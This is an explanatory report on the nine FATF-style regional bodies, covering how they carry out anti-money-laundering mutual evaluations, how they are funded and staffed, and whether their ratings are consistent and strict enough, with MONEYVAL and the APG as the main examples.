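# FATF-style regional bodies and the problem of extending standards to states without regulatory capacity

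## What are the FATF-style regional bodies?

The FATF-style regional bodies are nine intergovernmental organisations that promote the international rules against money laundering among their members and check whether those members apply them. The Paris-based Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the rules but has only 40 members. The regional bodies bring in nearly every other jurisdiction, from Nigeria and Pakistan to Tuvalu and the Holy See, and together with FATF they make up the Global Network.

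FATF's rules cover money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. They also cover terrorist financing and proliferation financing, which is the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. Criminal money crosses borders quickly, and a country whose banks make few checks on their customers weakens the controls of every country that does business with it. The large economies that founded FATF therefore had good reason to want small and poor states inside the system. Many of those states have few of the bank supervisors, financial investigators and specialised prosecutors needed to apply the rules.

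### FATF and its members

The G7 governments set up FATF at their 1989 Paris summit to study money laundering and recommend countermeasures. FATF started with 16 members. It issued 40 recommendations in its first year and has revised them several times since. It added terrorist financing to its mandate in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

The current FATF Recommendations also number 40. They call on each state to make money laundering a crime and give its authorities the power to confiscate the proceeds. The state should require banks, and other businesses that criminals use to move money, to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. It should also set up a national office, called a financial intelligence unit, to receive and analyse those reports, and help other countries with their investigations. The Recommendations are not a treaty. Each state implements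 them through its own laws, under pressure from periodic evaluations by other countries and from FATF's public lists of states with serious deficiencies.

FATF lists 38 member jurisdictions on its website. Most are large or rich economies, and they include every country in the G20. The word "jurisdiction" covers Hong Kong, which has a seat separate from China's. Two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, are also members, bringing the total to 40. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, but still counts Russia among the 38.

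In its annual report for 2023–24, FATF (2025) listed 208 jurisdictions in the Global Network, and 170 of them have no seat of their own in FATF. These 170 committed to apply the FATF Recommendations and undergo evaluation by joining a regional body. Any member of a regional body may attend FATF meetings and take part in its work, including drafting policy, as part of that body's delegation. A newer guest scheme lets a few countries attend in their own right, and FATF (2026) reported in June that Jamaica and Nigeria were continuing to do so. FATF's own members still make the decisions, by consensus, so most of the governments that must apply a new rule can contribute to drafting it but have no part in the final decision.

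### The nine bodies

The regional bodies differ a good deal in size and legal basis. The seats in the table come from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's directory, *FATF-Style Regional Bodies (FSRBs)*. The membership figures are a count of the jurisdictions in FATF's annual report and include FATF members that also belong to a regional body.

| Body | Region | Seat | Founded | Members | Legal form |
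|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG (Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering) | Asia and the Pacific, with Canada and the United States | Sydney | 1997 | 42 | Free-standing, under terms of reference agreed by members |
| CFATF (Caribbean Financial Action Task Force) | The Caribbean and some neighbours | Port of Spain | 1990–92 | 25 | Free-standing, under a memorandum of understanding |
| EAG (Eurasian Group) | Central Asia, Belarus, Russia, China and India | Moscow | 2004 | 9 | Free-standing, under a treaty since 2011 |
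| ESAAMLG (Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group) | Eastern and southern Africa | Dar es Salaam | 1999 | 20 | Free-standing, under a memorandum of understanding |
| GABAC (Task Force on Money Laundering in Central Africa) | Central Africa | Libreville | 2000 | 7 | Institution of the Central African Economic and Monetary Community |
| GAFILAT (Financial Action Task Force of Latin America) | Latin America | Buenos Aires | 2000 | 17 | Free-standing, under a memorandum of understanding |
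| GIABA (Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa) | West Africa | Dakar | 1999 | 17 | Institution of the Economic Community of West African States |
| MENAFATF (Middle East and North Africa Financial Action Task Force) | Middle East and North Africa | Manama | 2004 | 21 | Free-standing, under a memorandum of understanding |
| MONEYVAL (Council of Europe committee of experts) | European states, most of them outside FATF | Strasbourg | 1997 | 36 | Committee of the Council of Europe |

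Some entries behind these counts are out of date. For example, the annual report still lists Russia as a member of MONEYVAL, although the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022.

Three of the nine are part of larger organisations. MONEYVAL belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and GIABA to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). GABAC is part of the monetary community whose members share the Central African franc. The parent organisation supplies legal personality, staff contracts and an established administration. A regional body can also have members that its parent does not. Comoros and São Tomé and Príncipe belong to GIABA but not to ECOWAS, and Israel and the Holy See belong to MONEYVAL but not to the Council of Europe.

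The other six bodies have no parent organization, so their members must provide administration and funding themselves. The EAG is based on a treaty. The rest work under lighter instruments, mostly memoranda of understanding, which governments can sign without the parliamentary ratification that a treaty usually needs. This made these bodies quick to set up.

### The High-Level Principles

The High-Level Principles, which FATF (2012) adopted in October 2012 and last updated in February 2019, set out the rights and obligations of FATF and the regional bodies towards each other. No treaty places the regional bodies under FATF, and the Principles treat them as autonomous organisations. Each has its own members, chair and secretariat, and adopts its own evaluation reports. However, only FATF can set or interpret the standard. A regional body whose members find a Recommendation ill-suited to cash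 economies or very small administrations can argue for a change at FATF, but it cannot adopt a regional version.

The Principles also rest on a common interest in the FATF brand. All ten bodies evaluate countries against the same Recommendations and use the same ratings, which banks and governments abroad rely on to judge how risky a country is. If one body became known for lenient reports, good ratings from the others would be trusted less too. FATF therefore has a stake in the work of organisations it does not control, and the regional bodies have a reason to accept its scrutiny. An annex on financial governance, added in 2018, covers how the bodies fund their work.

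In practice the autonomy is mostly organisational. FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023), known as the Universal Procedures, leave each body some flexibility in how it runs an evaluation but require certain core elements in every evaluation. When FATF amends its procedures, the regional bodies amend theirs too. ESAAMLG (2025), for instance, revised its procedures to match FATF's 2022 amendments before it began a new round of evaluations. FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* makes the hierarchy explicit: the ministers of FATF's member governments undertake to ensure that all bodies keep to the shared principles and hold their members to account.

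The regional bodies' influence on FATF has grown, mainly through consultation. In 2024 FATF gave them a permanent seat in the Steering Group that advises its president. The working group that manages relations across the network has two co-chairs, who in mid-2024 came from GAFILAT and the United Kingdom. In June 2026 FATF launched an advisory Global Strategy Group, which brings together the chairs of the regional bodies under the FATF president.

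### How a mutual evaluation works

The regional bodies' work for FATF is mostly evaluation. They had carried out nearly 80% of the mutual evaluations in the last round by mid-2024, according to FATF. A mutual evaluation is a peer review in which officials on loan from other governments assess a country, with support from the permanent staff of the regional body or of FATF. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can also lead an assessment using the same standards.

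Work on an evaluation starts long before the visit. The secretariat assembles a team with financial, legal and law enforcement expertise. Finding these people takes effort, and they must complete training first. Of the first 209 experts to qualify for the new round, 126 came from FATF, 15 from the IMF and World Bank, and 68, about a third, from members of the regional bodies, which have most of the evaluations to do. The country under review sends in its laws, regulations and statistics, and its own assessment of its risks. The team then decides which risks and sectors need the closest attention. An island that sells company registrations to foreigners presents different risks from a country where traders carry cash over a long land border. In MONEYVAL's 2026 rules, a Council of Europe document, the section on this preparatory stage fills about five pages and the section on the visit about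 one.

The on-site visit usually lasts around two weeks. The assessors interview ministries, police, prosecutors, the financial intelligence unit and supervisors, as well as banks and other private firms. They ask for evidence of work done, such as how many laundering cases reached court, what a supervisor found in its last inspections, and how quickly the country answered a foreign request for bank records. The team then drafts a report with proposed ratings. The country comments on the draft, and reviewers from outside the team also read it.

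The draft then goes to a working group and on to the plenary, the meeting of all the body's members. The plenary debates the disputed points and can change a rating before it adopts the report. Before publication, the adopted report goes through a quality and consistency review, in which the rest of the Global Network can object to ratings that seem inconsistent with those given elsewhere.

In Canada's latest evaluation, for example, FATF's plenary adopted the report in June 2026, and FATF scheduled publication for September or October, after the review. Under the new round's rules, a country also receives a roadmap of the most important actions it should take and has three years to carry them out. Follow-up reports then track its progress. A country with very poor results may enter a separate process that can put it on the grey list, FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

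The Global Network opened the new round in 2024, and there are few results so far. FATF's plenary adopted its first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. It adopted three more, on Austria, Italy and Singapore, in February 2026 (FATF 2026). Most countries' latest published ratings therefore come from the previous round, which used a 2013 methodology.

### Two kinds of rating

Each report grades a country on two scales. The first, technical compliance, is whether the country has the laws, powers and institutions that the Recommendations require. Assessors rate the country on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The second, effectiveness, is whether those laws and institutions produce results. Assessors rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of eleven Immediate Outcomes, such as whether the authorities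 investigate money laundering and prosecute the launderers. A country can do well on the first scale and badly on the second, because a parliament can pass a model law in a few months, while building a record of convictions takes years and needs trained people.

Albania, which MONEYVAL evaluated in December 2018, shows how ratings on the two scales change over time. According to FATF's *4th Round Ratings* (2025), Albania was first rated non-compliant with the Recommendation on sanctions against proliferation financing and partially compliant with the one on sanctions against terrorist financing. By May 2023, follow-up reports had raised these ratings to partially compliant and compliant respectively, and had improved several other technical ratings. A country's rating can also fall if it does not adapt to a change in the standard. The one rating that fell, for Recommendation 15 on new technologies,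 dropped from largely to partially compliant after FATF extended the Recommendation to cover virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies.

Albania's eleven effectiveness ratings were the same in both years: two substantial, seven moderate and two low. Its police and supervisors may still have made progress, because effectiveness ratings normally cannot change until a country's next full evaluation. Assessors can usually write a follow-up report from documents such as new laws, but they need interviews and case files to judge results. Much of the visible change across the network is therefore in law. The regional bodies adopted around 90 follow-up reports in 2023–24, and more than 50 of these concerned requests for better technical ratings.

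### Countries that belong to two bodies

The annual report lists 21 of FATF's 38 member jurisdictions under a regional body as well, including the United States in the APG, Mexico in GAFILAT and South Africa in ESAAMLG. China, India and Russia are each listed under two. Every jurisdiction that belongs to two regional bodies is also a FATF member.

FATF and the regional body usually hold one joint evaluation of such a country instead of two separate ones. FATF organises it, and its plenary discusses the report first. The regional body contributes assessors and then adopts the same report. FATF evaluated Canada jointly with the APG and, in the previous round, India with both the APG and the EAG. It also evaluated Kuwait jointly with MENAFATF, although Kuwait has no FATF seat of its own and takes part through the Gulf Co-operation Council. Joint evaluations are routine enough that the procedures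 GIABA (2026) issued for its third round have a chapter on them, even though no GIABA member belongs to FATF yet. If a country belongs only to FATF, as Türkiye does, FATF evaluates it alone.

Double membership also means that a country can lose one seat and remain in the system. When FATF suspended Russia, Russia kept its rights in the EAG and still had to implement the standards and pay its FATF dues, according to the FATF statement reproduced in Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*. The suspension was still in force in June 2026.

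## How much money and staff do the regional bodies have?

The regional bodies carry out most of the network's evaluations, but the two largest have much smaller secretariats than FATF. MONEYVAL had 18 staff at the end of 2024 for the 33 jurisdictions it evaluates. The APG lists 26 permanent posts for 42 members. FATF had 68 staff and a budget of €14.3 million for 38 member jurisdictions. All three depend on money or staff that individual governments give voluntarily and can withdraw.

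### Budgets and headcounts

FATF itself is small for an international organisation. In its annual report for 2023–24, FATF compared its budget of about 15 million with those of the OECD, Interpol and two United Nations offices, the smallest of which was 122 million dollars. Salaries and related costs took €10.5 million, or 73%, of FATF's budget for the 2024 financial year. Travel cost about €1 million, and the OECD, which houses the secretariat in Paris, charged €944,000 for overheads.

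Of the 68 staff, 51 work on policy, and eight of the total are on secondment or loan from governments. Besides working on evaluations, they draft changes to the standards, support the reviews that lead to the grey list, run a training institute in Busan and help the regional bodies. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, a trade-press article, gives a headcount of 71 for an earlier year. Since then, the budget has risen by 11%, while the headcount has fallen by three.

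MONEYVAL's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) lists 18 people in its secretariat: an executive secretary, a deputy, twelve administrators and four assistants. Six of the administrators came from the Council of Europe, and the other six were seconded by the governments of Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom. The secondees made up a third of the secretariat. The secretariat also spends some of its time serving the states that are party to the Council of Europe's convention on money laundering and confiscation.

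About a quarter of the APG secretariat's posts are for evaluations. APG's *Role and Responsibilities of the Secretariat* assigns seven of the 26 posts to mutual evaluations, seven to technical assistance and training, four to research and implementation, and six to governance and policy, including finance and events. The other two are the executive secretary and deputy. Some of this overhead would be hard to cut in a body of any size, because someone has to keep the accounts and organise an annual meeting for some 400 delegates even in a year with few evaluations.

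The bodies differ in how promptly they publish annual reports. The APG has published one for 2024–25 that covers its financial performance, and CFATF (2026) released its report for the same year in April. In September 2025, the newest regular report on ESAAMLG's *Annual Reports* page was for 2016–17, although ESAAMLG had also issued reports for its 20th and 25th anniversaries. It has a budget, finance and audit committee, so its members presumably see more recent accounts than the public does.

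MONEYVAL and the APG are probably among the better-supported regional bodies. The Council of Europe supports MONEYVAL, and the APG's members include the United States, China and Japan. GABAC's seven members are all in Central Africa, and none has an economy as large as those. The gap in money and staff between FATF and the poorest regional bodies may therefore be wider than the figures for MONEYVAL and the APG suggest.

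### Where the money comes from

The APG gets most of its funding from members' dues. It says each member's share is set by a formula based on GDP, so Japan pays far more than Tuvalu. FATF uses the OECD's scale, which also follows the size of each economy. Scaling dues this way keeps membership affordable for very small states, but it makes the budget depend on a few large contributors.

The APG also relies on Australia for its legal and administrative base. Because it is not a legal entity separate from its members, the Australian Federal Police hosts the secretariat on the government's behalf. The staff have no diplomatic or tax immunities. Australian law treats the dues as public funds, which the government holds in a special account audited monthly and at the end of the year. Private auditors then examine the accounts, and the APG publishes their report. This arrangement gives the APG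 sound financial controls but ties its secretariat to one member's administration.

MONEYVAL gets this kind of support from the Council of Europe, but work beyond its ordinary budget depends on voluntary contributions from states. MONEYVAL received only one in 2024, from Romania. In the introduction to the annual report, MONEYVAL's chair, Nicola Muccioli, asked all members for contributions. The report's summary includes the same appeal and a request for governments to lend experienced officials.

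Donors often restrict voluntary contributions to a particular purpose. New Zealand pays for a team within the APG secretariat that works only with Pacific island members, and four of the secretariat's 26 posts have "Pacific" in their titles. The grant entered a second five-year phase in 2023, according to the official report of Chinese Taipei's delegation to the 2024 APG meeting (蘇, 林 and colleagues, 2024, *參加 2024 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告*). Five years is long enough to hire people and plan a programme, but the APG cannot move this team to Nepal or Laos if the need there becomes greater.

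The APG plans to use Canada's contribution for assessor training, technical assistance and evaluations in the new round. The APG links the contribution to a G7 call for stronger collective action against financial crime. Such political attention could bring in other donors, but it could also shift elsewhere before the round ends.

Secondments are also voluntary contributions, made in staff time. FATF's staff costs averaged about €154,000 a person in 2024. At that rate, the work of MONEYVAL's six secondees would be worth roughly €900,000 a year, although pay in Strasbourg may differ. Secondees bring recent experience from national agencies, and MONEYVAL points out that they take useful knowledge home. The drawback for the secretariat is turnover, because a secondee may leave soon after learning how to run an evaluation, and a replacement then has to learn it from the start.

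Secondees can also create conflicts of interest. Armenia had an official in MONEYVAL's secretariat in the year MONEYVAL began its new evaluation of Armenia. An official in that position would need to stay out of the evaluation, leaving one fewer person to share the work in a secretariat of only 18.

The APG has been reconsidering its staffing. In March 2025 the whole secretariat spent three days at a planning forum on its priorities and operating model (APG 2025). That August, its annual meeting discussed a long-term resource plan and a secondment policy, and adopted the budget for 2025–26, according to the People's Bank of China's *The 27th Annual Meeting of the APG Held in Japan* (2025). At the 2024 meeting, 蘇 and colleagues had already discussed with the secretariat a plan to lend it an official from Chinese Taipei.

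### The rule on core funding

The High-Level Principles require a regional body's core funding to come from its members and to cover all its core functions. Members owe dues every year, so dues suit evaluations, which have to continue for years on a published schedule whether or not a donor comes forward.

MONEYVAL does not appear to meet this standard. Its strategy for 2023–27 sets basic objectives, which are its statutory duties, and development objectives, such as regional research. MONEYVAL says it relies on extrabudgetary funding to make progress on both. Half of its administrators are on loan, and it would struggle to keep to its evaluation schedule with only its permanent staff. The APG seems closer to meeting the standard, since dues are meant to pay for the secretariat and its activities, but part of Canada's contribution also goes to evaluations.

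Romania and Canada are members of the bodies they help, as are all the governments that lend staff to MONEYVAL except the United Kingdom. Most of this support therefore arguably comes from members, as the rule requires. But voluntary contributions are a poor substitute for dues. The government that gives them can choose their purpose and decide not to renew them, and the secretariat cannot safely rely on them to fund a permanent job.

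FATF has had the same problem. Voluntary contributions for specific projects made up 34% of its budget in 2023–24, or nearly €4.9 million. In April 2024 its ministers committed to increase core funding, while still welcoming voluntary contributions (FATF 2024). T. Raja Kumar, then FATF's president, said the change would give professional staff job security and allow better planning. The commitment covered only FATF's own budget, so the regional bodies must seek a similar increase from their own members or parent organisations.

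### How much work falls on each secretariat

MONEYVAL's new round has a seven-year cycle, so it must evaluate about 4.7 of its 33 jurisdictions a year. That is over a quarter more than in the previous round, when it adopted 33 reports between December 2015 and December 2024, or about 3.7 a year. MONEYVAL expects the shorter cycle to need more resources, and its members met in July 2024 to discuss what the new methodology would require.

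The table compares this load with those of FATF and the APG. It applies MONEYVAL's seven-year cycle to all three so that the ratios are comparable. The staff figures count everyone in each secretariat, including people who do not work on evaluations.

| | FATF | MONEYVAL | APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 68 | 18 | 26 |
| Jurisdictions to evaluate | 38 | 33 | 42 |
| Staff per jurisdiction | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
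| Evaluations a year on a seven-year cycle | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Staff for each yearly evaluation | 12.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

FATF has about three times as many staff per evaluation as either regional body. MONEYVAL would need 59 people to match it. The result does not depend much on the length of the evaluation cycle, because FATF's staff ratio would fall to MONEYVAL's only if FATF evaluated each member about every two years.

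The difference in staff who work on evaluations is probably smaller, because FATF has global duties that the regional bodies do not, such as writing and interpreting the standards, which takes much of its policy staff's time. But the regional bodies must follow FATF's work as well as do their own. MONEYVAL reports that its members and secretariat devote substantial resources to FATF's working groups, and in 2024 it sent delegations to all three FATF plenaries.

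Joint evaluations reduce the APG's workload somewhat. *APG年次総会の東京開催の模様とその成果* (奥, 山﨑 and colleagues, 2025), an article by Japanese finance ministry officials, lists the APG's 42 members, 12 of which also belong to FATF. FATF normally organises the evaluations of those 12, which leaves the APG's seven evaluation staff to organise the other 30, or 4.3 a year. The first three reports that the APG adopted in the new round, in July 2026, all came from joint evaluations (APG, 2026). Most of the evaluations it must lead are still to come, and the schedule agreed in 2024 runs to at least 2031, when Tuvalu's is due.

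The workload is also uneven. The APG adopted five evaluation reports at its 2024 meeting, on India, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste, but only two in 2025. 蘇 and colleagues report that the committee preparing these decisions ran short of time in 2024 and had to leave several disputed points in the Timor-Leste, Papua New Guinea and Nauru reports to the plenary. Even with an average of six evaluations a year, the same few people may therefore have to prepare several reports at once in some months.

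### What a small secretariat does less of

Evaluations have fixed dates, so other work is more likely to wait when staff are short. In 2024 MONEYVAL completed the last evaluations of its old round and carried out the Global Network's first on-site visit of the new round. But it had not yet produced anything towards another objective in its strategy, which was to develop benchmarks for measuring its own impact. MONEYVAL does not say that staffing caused the delay, but it says it needs much more voluntary funding to carry out its development objectives in full.

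Research on regional risks often depends on a member willing to lead it. Ukraine, for example, leads MONEYVAL's study of money laundering linked to armed conflict. The APG finished three research projects in 2023, including one on the proceeds of illegal fishing, a subject of particular concern to Pacific states. That November its secretariat asked members to propose new projects and people to lead them, but it had received no proposals by the following September, according to 蘇 and colleagues. By July 2026, however, the APG had reported on cyber-scam centres and human trafficking and was starting a project on laundering through trade.

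Training depends on outside support too. MONEYVAL held three courses for assessors in 2024 with help from Finland, Latvia and Luxembourg, and Japan offered to host one for the APG in Tokyo that December. FATF provides some of the training and says it trained more than 3,000 officials across the network between 2022 and 2024.

Follow-up and evaluations take up the same staff's time. MONEYVAL adopted 11 follow-up reports in 2024, alongside three full evaluations, and had five members under special procedures for persistent gaps in their laws. It amended its rules that year to simplify follow-up reporting. It also ended follow-up under the old evaluation round for six members, including Albania and Hungary, to prepare for the new one. This frees staff time, but those members face less regular scrutiny until their next evaluation.

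Drafting and translation are harder to postpone. MONEYVAL's members legislate in more than twenty languages, and assessors need accurate translations of the laws they rate. Officials from different countries write parts of each report, and the secretariat must then make the parts consistent. With fewer staff, it has less time to catch errors and contradictions. A panel of five independent experts provides some help by checking draft reports and attending MONEYVAL's plenaries.

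The secretariats' budgets also leave out much of the labour in an evaluation. National agencies lend the assessors, who often do this work on top of their normal jobs. In 2024 the APG added an item to its annual meeting to thank assessors and reviewers for their time. Chinese Taipei had supplied assessors for the evaluations of Nauru and the Marshall Islands. MONEYVAL reports concern that some of its members take part much less than others. A government with only a handful of financial crime specialists may have to leave important work undone when it lends one.

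## How uneven are the regional bodies' evaluations?

Countries outside FATF have received much lower ratings for effectiveness than FATF members. This gap cannot show whether the regional bodies judge more strictly than FATF, because the countries they judge are so different from FATF's members. The way the bodies choose assessors, check each other's reports and answer requests for better ratings is better evidence of the quality of their evaluations. On these points MONEYVAL shows little sign of systematic leniency, but there is much less evidence on most of the other regional bodies.

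Evaluations could be uneven in several ways. One body might be stricter than another, so that the same laws and court records receive a "substantial" rating in one region and a "moderate" one in another. Reports might differ in depth, with some teams testing whether a supervisor's inspections change what banks do and others only counting the inspections. Some bodies may also be slower than others, which leaves banks and foreign governments relying on old ratings. Assessors may lack experience, and a body may be too lenient with members that don't fix the problems their reports identify.

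These faults need not go together. Inexperienced assessors, for instance, can be harsh, because someone unsure how to weigh a risk may apply the standard literally. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) describes a 2008 evaluation that rated Mauritius only partially compliant on supervision for highly technical reasons, such as regulations that did not deal explicitly enough with money transfer firms. The assessors had not examined whether much money was being laundered through those firms.

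### How the quality and consistency review works

The Global Network's main safeguard against uneven reports is the quality and consistency review, which has one stage before a report is adopted and another after. The account below follows the September 2022 version of FATF's Universal Procedures, which was written for the last round and still applies to countries in follow-up from it. FATF last amended the procedures for the new round in June 2026.

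Each body runs its own review before adopting a report. The review must be as rigorous as FATF's and include at least one expert from outside the body. The reviewers first look at the scoping note, in which the assessors set out the risks and sectors they plan to concentrate on. Later they comment on the draft report, and the assessors must respond to every substantive comment from an external reviewer. The draft then goes to all the body's members and to FATF's members at least five weeks before the plenary, with the reviewers' conclusions and the assessors' response. A FATF official attends the plenary to advise on interpreting the standard. Even if the body has a council of ministers, officials adopt the report, and publication must not wait for the ministers' approval.

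The second stage begins once the plenary has adopted the report:

1. The body sends the corrected text to the country within a week. The country has two weeks to confirm that it is accurate or point out typographical errors.
2. The FATF secretariat circulates the final version to FATF's members, the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank. The regional bodies forward it to their own members. Anyone who sees a serious problem has two weeks to report it on a standard form.
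3. A concern goes further only if at least two parties raise it and at least one of them took part in adopting the report. The evaluated country does not count as one of the two.
4. The co-chairs of FATF's Evaluations and Compliance Group decide whether the concern appears serious enough to pursue. If they think not, they explain why in a short note, and the body can publish the report.
5. If they think it is, the FATF secretariat writes a paper on the problem, which includes comparisons with earlier FATF reports on similar issues. The full group then decides whether the problem could damage the credibility of the FATF brand as a whole.
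6. The group refers a failing report to FATF's plenary, which can ask the regional body to reconsider or change it. The body may not publish until the matter is settled.

The procedures give four examples of failure: ratings that clearly do not fit the analysis, a serious misinterpretation of the standard, systematic misuse of an important part of the methodology, and credit for laws not yet in force.

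FATF cannot rewrite another organisation's report, but it can refuse to recognise it. A report that fails the review and stays uncorrected loses the common cover page that all ten bodies use, and the country counts as not assessed. This would be a heavy penalty for the country, which would already have agreed a timetable at least 14 months before the plenary and supplied evidence on all 40 Recommendations and eleven outcomes. The regional body would have little to gain from refusing to correct the report.

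The procedures reserve this second stage for "highly exceptional situations". They require publication of the finished report but not of the objections or the group's papers, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the review changed a rating, though they can see how long it takes. Under the 2022 version, publication was expected within six weeks of adoption if nobody pursued a concern. FATF adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and scheduled publication for September or October, at least ten weeks later. It announced that schedule as soon as the plenary ended, so the longer wait appears to be part of the new round's timetable rather than the result of an objection.

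The review also covers some follow-up reports. In March 2018, CFATF changed its procedures to require the review whenever a member seeks a better technical rating. By 2022 the common rules exempted follow-up reports if nobody had raised a concern about their quality before or during the plenary. FATF's members still receive these reports in advance and have two weeks to comment.

The review is better suited to catching a single bad report than a pattern across a region's reports. If a plenary always chose the higher of two defensible ratings, each report could pass because no single rating would be clearly wrong, but the region's ratings as a whole would be too generous. Halliday and colleagues point out that what counts as fully effective performance is a matter of judgment and open to dispute, which leaves room for this kind of leniency.

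### The gap between FATF members and everyone else

FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) compiles ratings for the 120 countries with evaluation reports published by December 2021, out of 205 jurisdictions then in the network. It separates FATF members from countries that belong only to a regional body. The technical ratings include later upgrades unless otherwise noted in the table. The effectiveness ratings come from the original evaluations.

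| Share of good ratings | FATF members | Regional-body members |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations (compliant or largely compliant) | 85% | 73% |
| Recommendation 1, on assessing risk: at evaluation | about 76% | about 42% |
| Recommendation 1: after follow-up | 90% | 69% |
| All eleven Immediate Outcomes (high or substantial) | 43% | 14% |
| Immediate Outcome 1, on understanding and acting on risk | 83% | 19% |

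FATF members and countries outside FATF score fairly similarly on technical compliance but very differently on effectiveness. This may be because countries outside FATF have weaker systems, the regional bodies are stricter, or FATF is too lenient with its own members, which include most of the world's large financial centres.

The timing of countries' own risk assessments is a good explanation for the widest gap, on understanding risk, and it has nothing to do with the assessors. FATF read 59 of the reports closely, 29 on its own members and 30 on others. More than half of these countries had only just carried out their first assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing risks, and most of that group belonged only to regional bodies. Nearly two-thirds of the 59 had finished an assessment in the year before the visit. A government that identified its main risks only a few months before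 the visit has had little time to move investigators or rewrite its policies, so a competent team from any body would probably rate it low.

In the third round, from 2003 to 2012, the worry was that countries' ratings were too similar. Halliday and colleagues observed that some countries with high corruption and huge illicit flows had received ratings on core Recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. The method used in that round mostly checked whether laws and agencies existed. The wider spread in effectiveness ratings since then is consistent with assessors having begun to tell strong systems from weak ones.

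MONEYVAL's record shows how much an average depends on who is being evaluated. Its 33 evaluations in the last round produced 363 effectiveness ratings, of which 85, or 23%, were high or substantial, well above the 14% FATF found for regional-body members in general. But MONEYVAL's members include EU states and offshore financial centres with well-staffed regulators, so they might be expected to do better. Within eight months in 2024, the same plenary adopted reports giving Jersey seven good ratings out of eleven, Guernsey six, and Bosnia and Herzegovina none. A body whose members were more like Bosnia and Herzegovina would have a very low average without being any stricter.

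### What would show that a body is lenient

The most direct test of unevenness would be for two bodies to evaluate the same country separately. The Global Network's joint evaluations save a country that belongs to two bodies from a second visit, but they produce only one set of findings, so there are no separate results to compare.

A researcher could instead compare countries that have similar incomes, levels of corruption and financial sectors but belong to different bodies. This would work less well for the Central African states that share a currency and a regional banking regulator, because they have few close counterparts elsewhere. Any difference in their ratings might reflect either the region or the assessors.

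The IMF's evaluations could serve as a partial benchmark, because its own permanent staff have evaluated countries in several regions. By late 2012 it had carried out more than 35 evaluations against the 2003 standard. If a regional body's ratings were regularly higher than the IMF's for comparable neighbours, that would suggest leniency. Halliday and colleagues did not attempt this comparison. They conducted more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department, spoke to FATF officials, examined four IMF assessments in detail and visited three of the countries. Their study is therefore strong on how assessments were made but offers little evidence on whether one body was stricter than another.

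Another test would look at countries near the threshold for entering the FATF process that can lead to the grey list. In the last round, one way to enter was to score low or moderate on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, with at least two lows. Bosnia and Herzegovina received nine moderates and two lows. If MONEYVAL's plenary had raised either low to moderate, the country would no longer have met this criterion, although others might still have applied. The plenary kept both, and FATF put the country on the grey list in June 2026. One case cannot establish a pattern, but if another body had an unusual number of members with ten moderates and one low, it would be reasonable to suspect its plenary of protecting them.

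Every delegation receives the assessors' draft ratings before the plenary, so the network could also count how often each plenary raises or lowers them. A body that mostly raised ratings, and did so more than its counterparts, would need to explain why.

None of these tests can show which body is appropriately strict, because nobody has a reliable independent measure of how much laundering each country prevents. Halliday and colleagues found no serious research showing that countries with better compliance scores had smaller money laundering problems.

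### Who carries out the evaluations

The most serious problem Halliday and colleagues identified with assessors was that a large proportion had taken part in only one evaluation. These assessors have no earlier evaluation of their own to compare with, and they take their experience back to a national agency after the plenary. Most assessors also had only modest training in analysing crime and laundering risks, which the newer methodology requires them to judge.

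Consistency therefore depends heavily on the secretariat, whose staff remember what previous plenaries decided. FATF asks them to guide assessors in line with those decisions and to check that the evidence supports the analysis. It recommends two or three secretariat staff for most evaluations, but secretariats the size of MONEYVAL's or the APG's find it hard to provide that many when several evaluations overlap.

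Suitable teams are also hard to assemble. Under the procedures, bodies should consider candidates' expertise and whether they know the country's language, its type of legal system, and the size and trading links of its economy. A region with few trained officials or several working languages will have to compromise on some of these. The shortage of trained officials seems likely to continue in the new round, since so few of the first experts to qualify came from members of the regional bodies.

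MONEYVAL's three evaluations adopted in 2024 drew on assessors from 15 jurisdictions. Malta contributed to all three teams. South Africa helped evaluate Jersey and Morocco helped evaluate Guernsey, so officials from other regions could compare MONEYVAL's practice with their own. The FATF secretariat reviewed each draft. Even so, the pool was small enough for roles to overlap. Guernsey supplied a reviewer for the report on Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the same plenary adopted the reports on both jurisdictions. Officials learn from each other's evaluations, but they may also hesitate to criticize a colleague who will soon evaluate them.

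Pressure on a secretariat can also show in its writing. MONEYVAL's annual report describes Guernsey's money laundering investigations and prosecutions as effective, but on the same page it lists the rating for that outcome as low. The executive summary agrees with the low rating. The error is in the annual report's summary and may not appear in the evaluation itself. In an evaluation report, a mismatch like this would be the first of the four examples of failure that FATF's procedures list.

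MONEYVAL has been more regular, adopting each of its last three reports seven to ten months after the visit. The long gap between evaluations does more to make ratings outdated than the delay in adopting reports. MONEYVAL adopted Hungary's last evaluation in September 2016 and scheduled the next visit for October 2026, so foreign banks have had to rely on the same effectiveness ratings for a decade. Across the network, 85 of the 205 jurisdictions still had no published evaluation under the 2013 methodology more than eight years after FATF issued it.

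### Do upgrades show reform or leniency?

The common rules leave the regional bodies more discretion in follow-up than in the evaluation itself. FATF generally expects a country to fix most of its technical deficiencies within three years, but each body's plenary may decide how far this applies to a particular member. The bodies should also aim to use FATF's thresholds when deciding which members need closer monitoring because of poor effectiveness, though the wording allows them to choose others.

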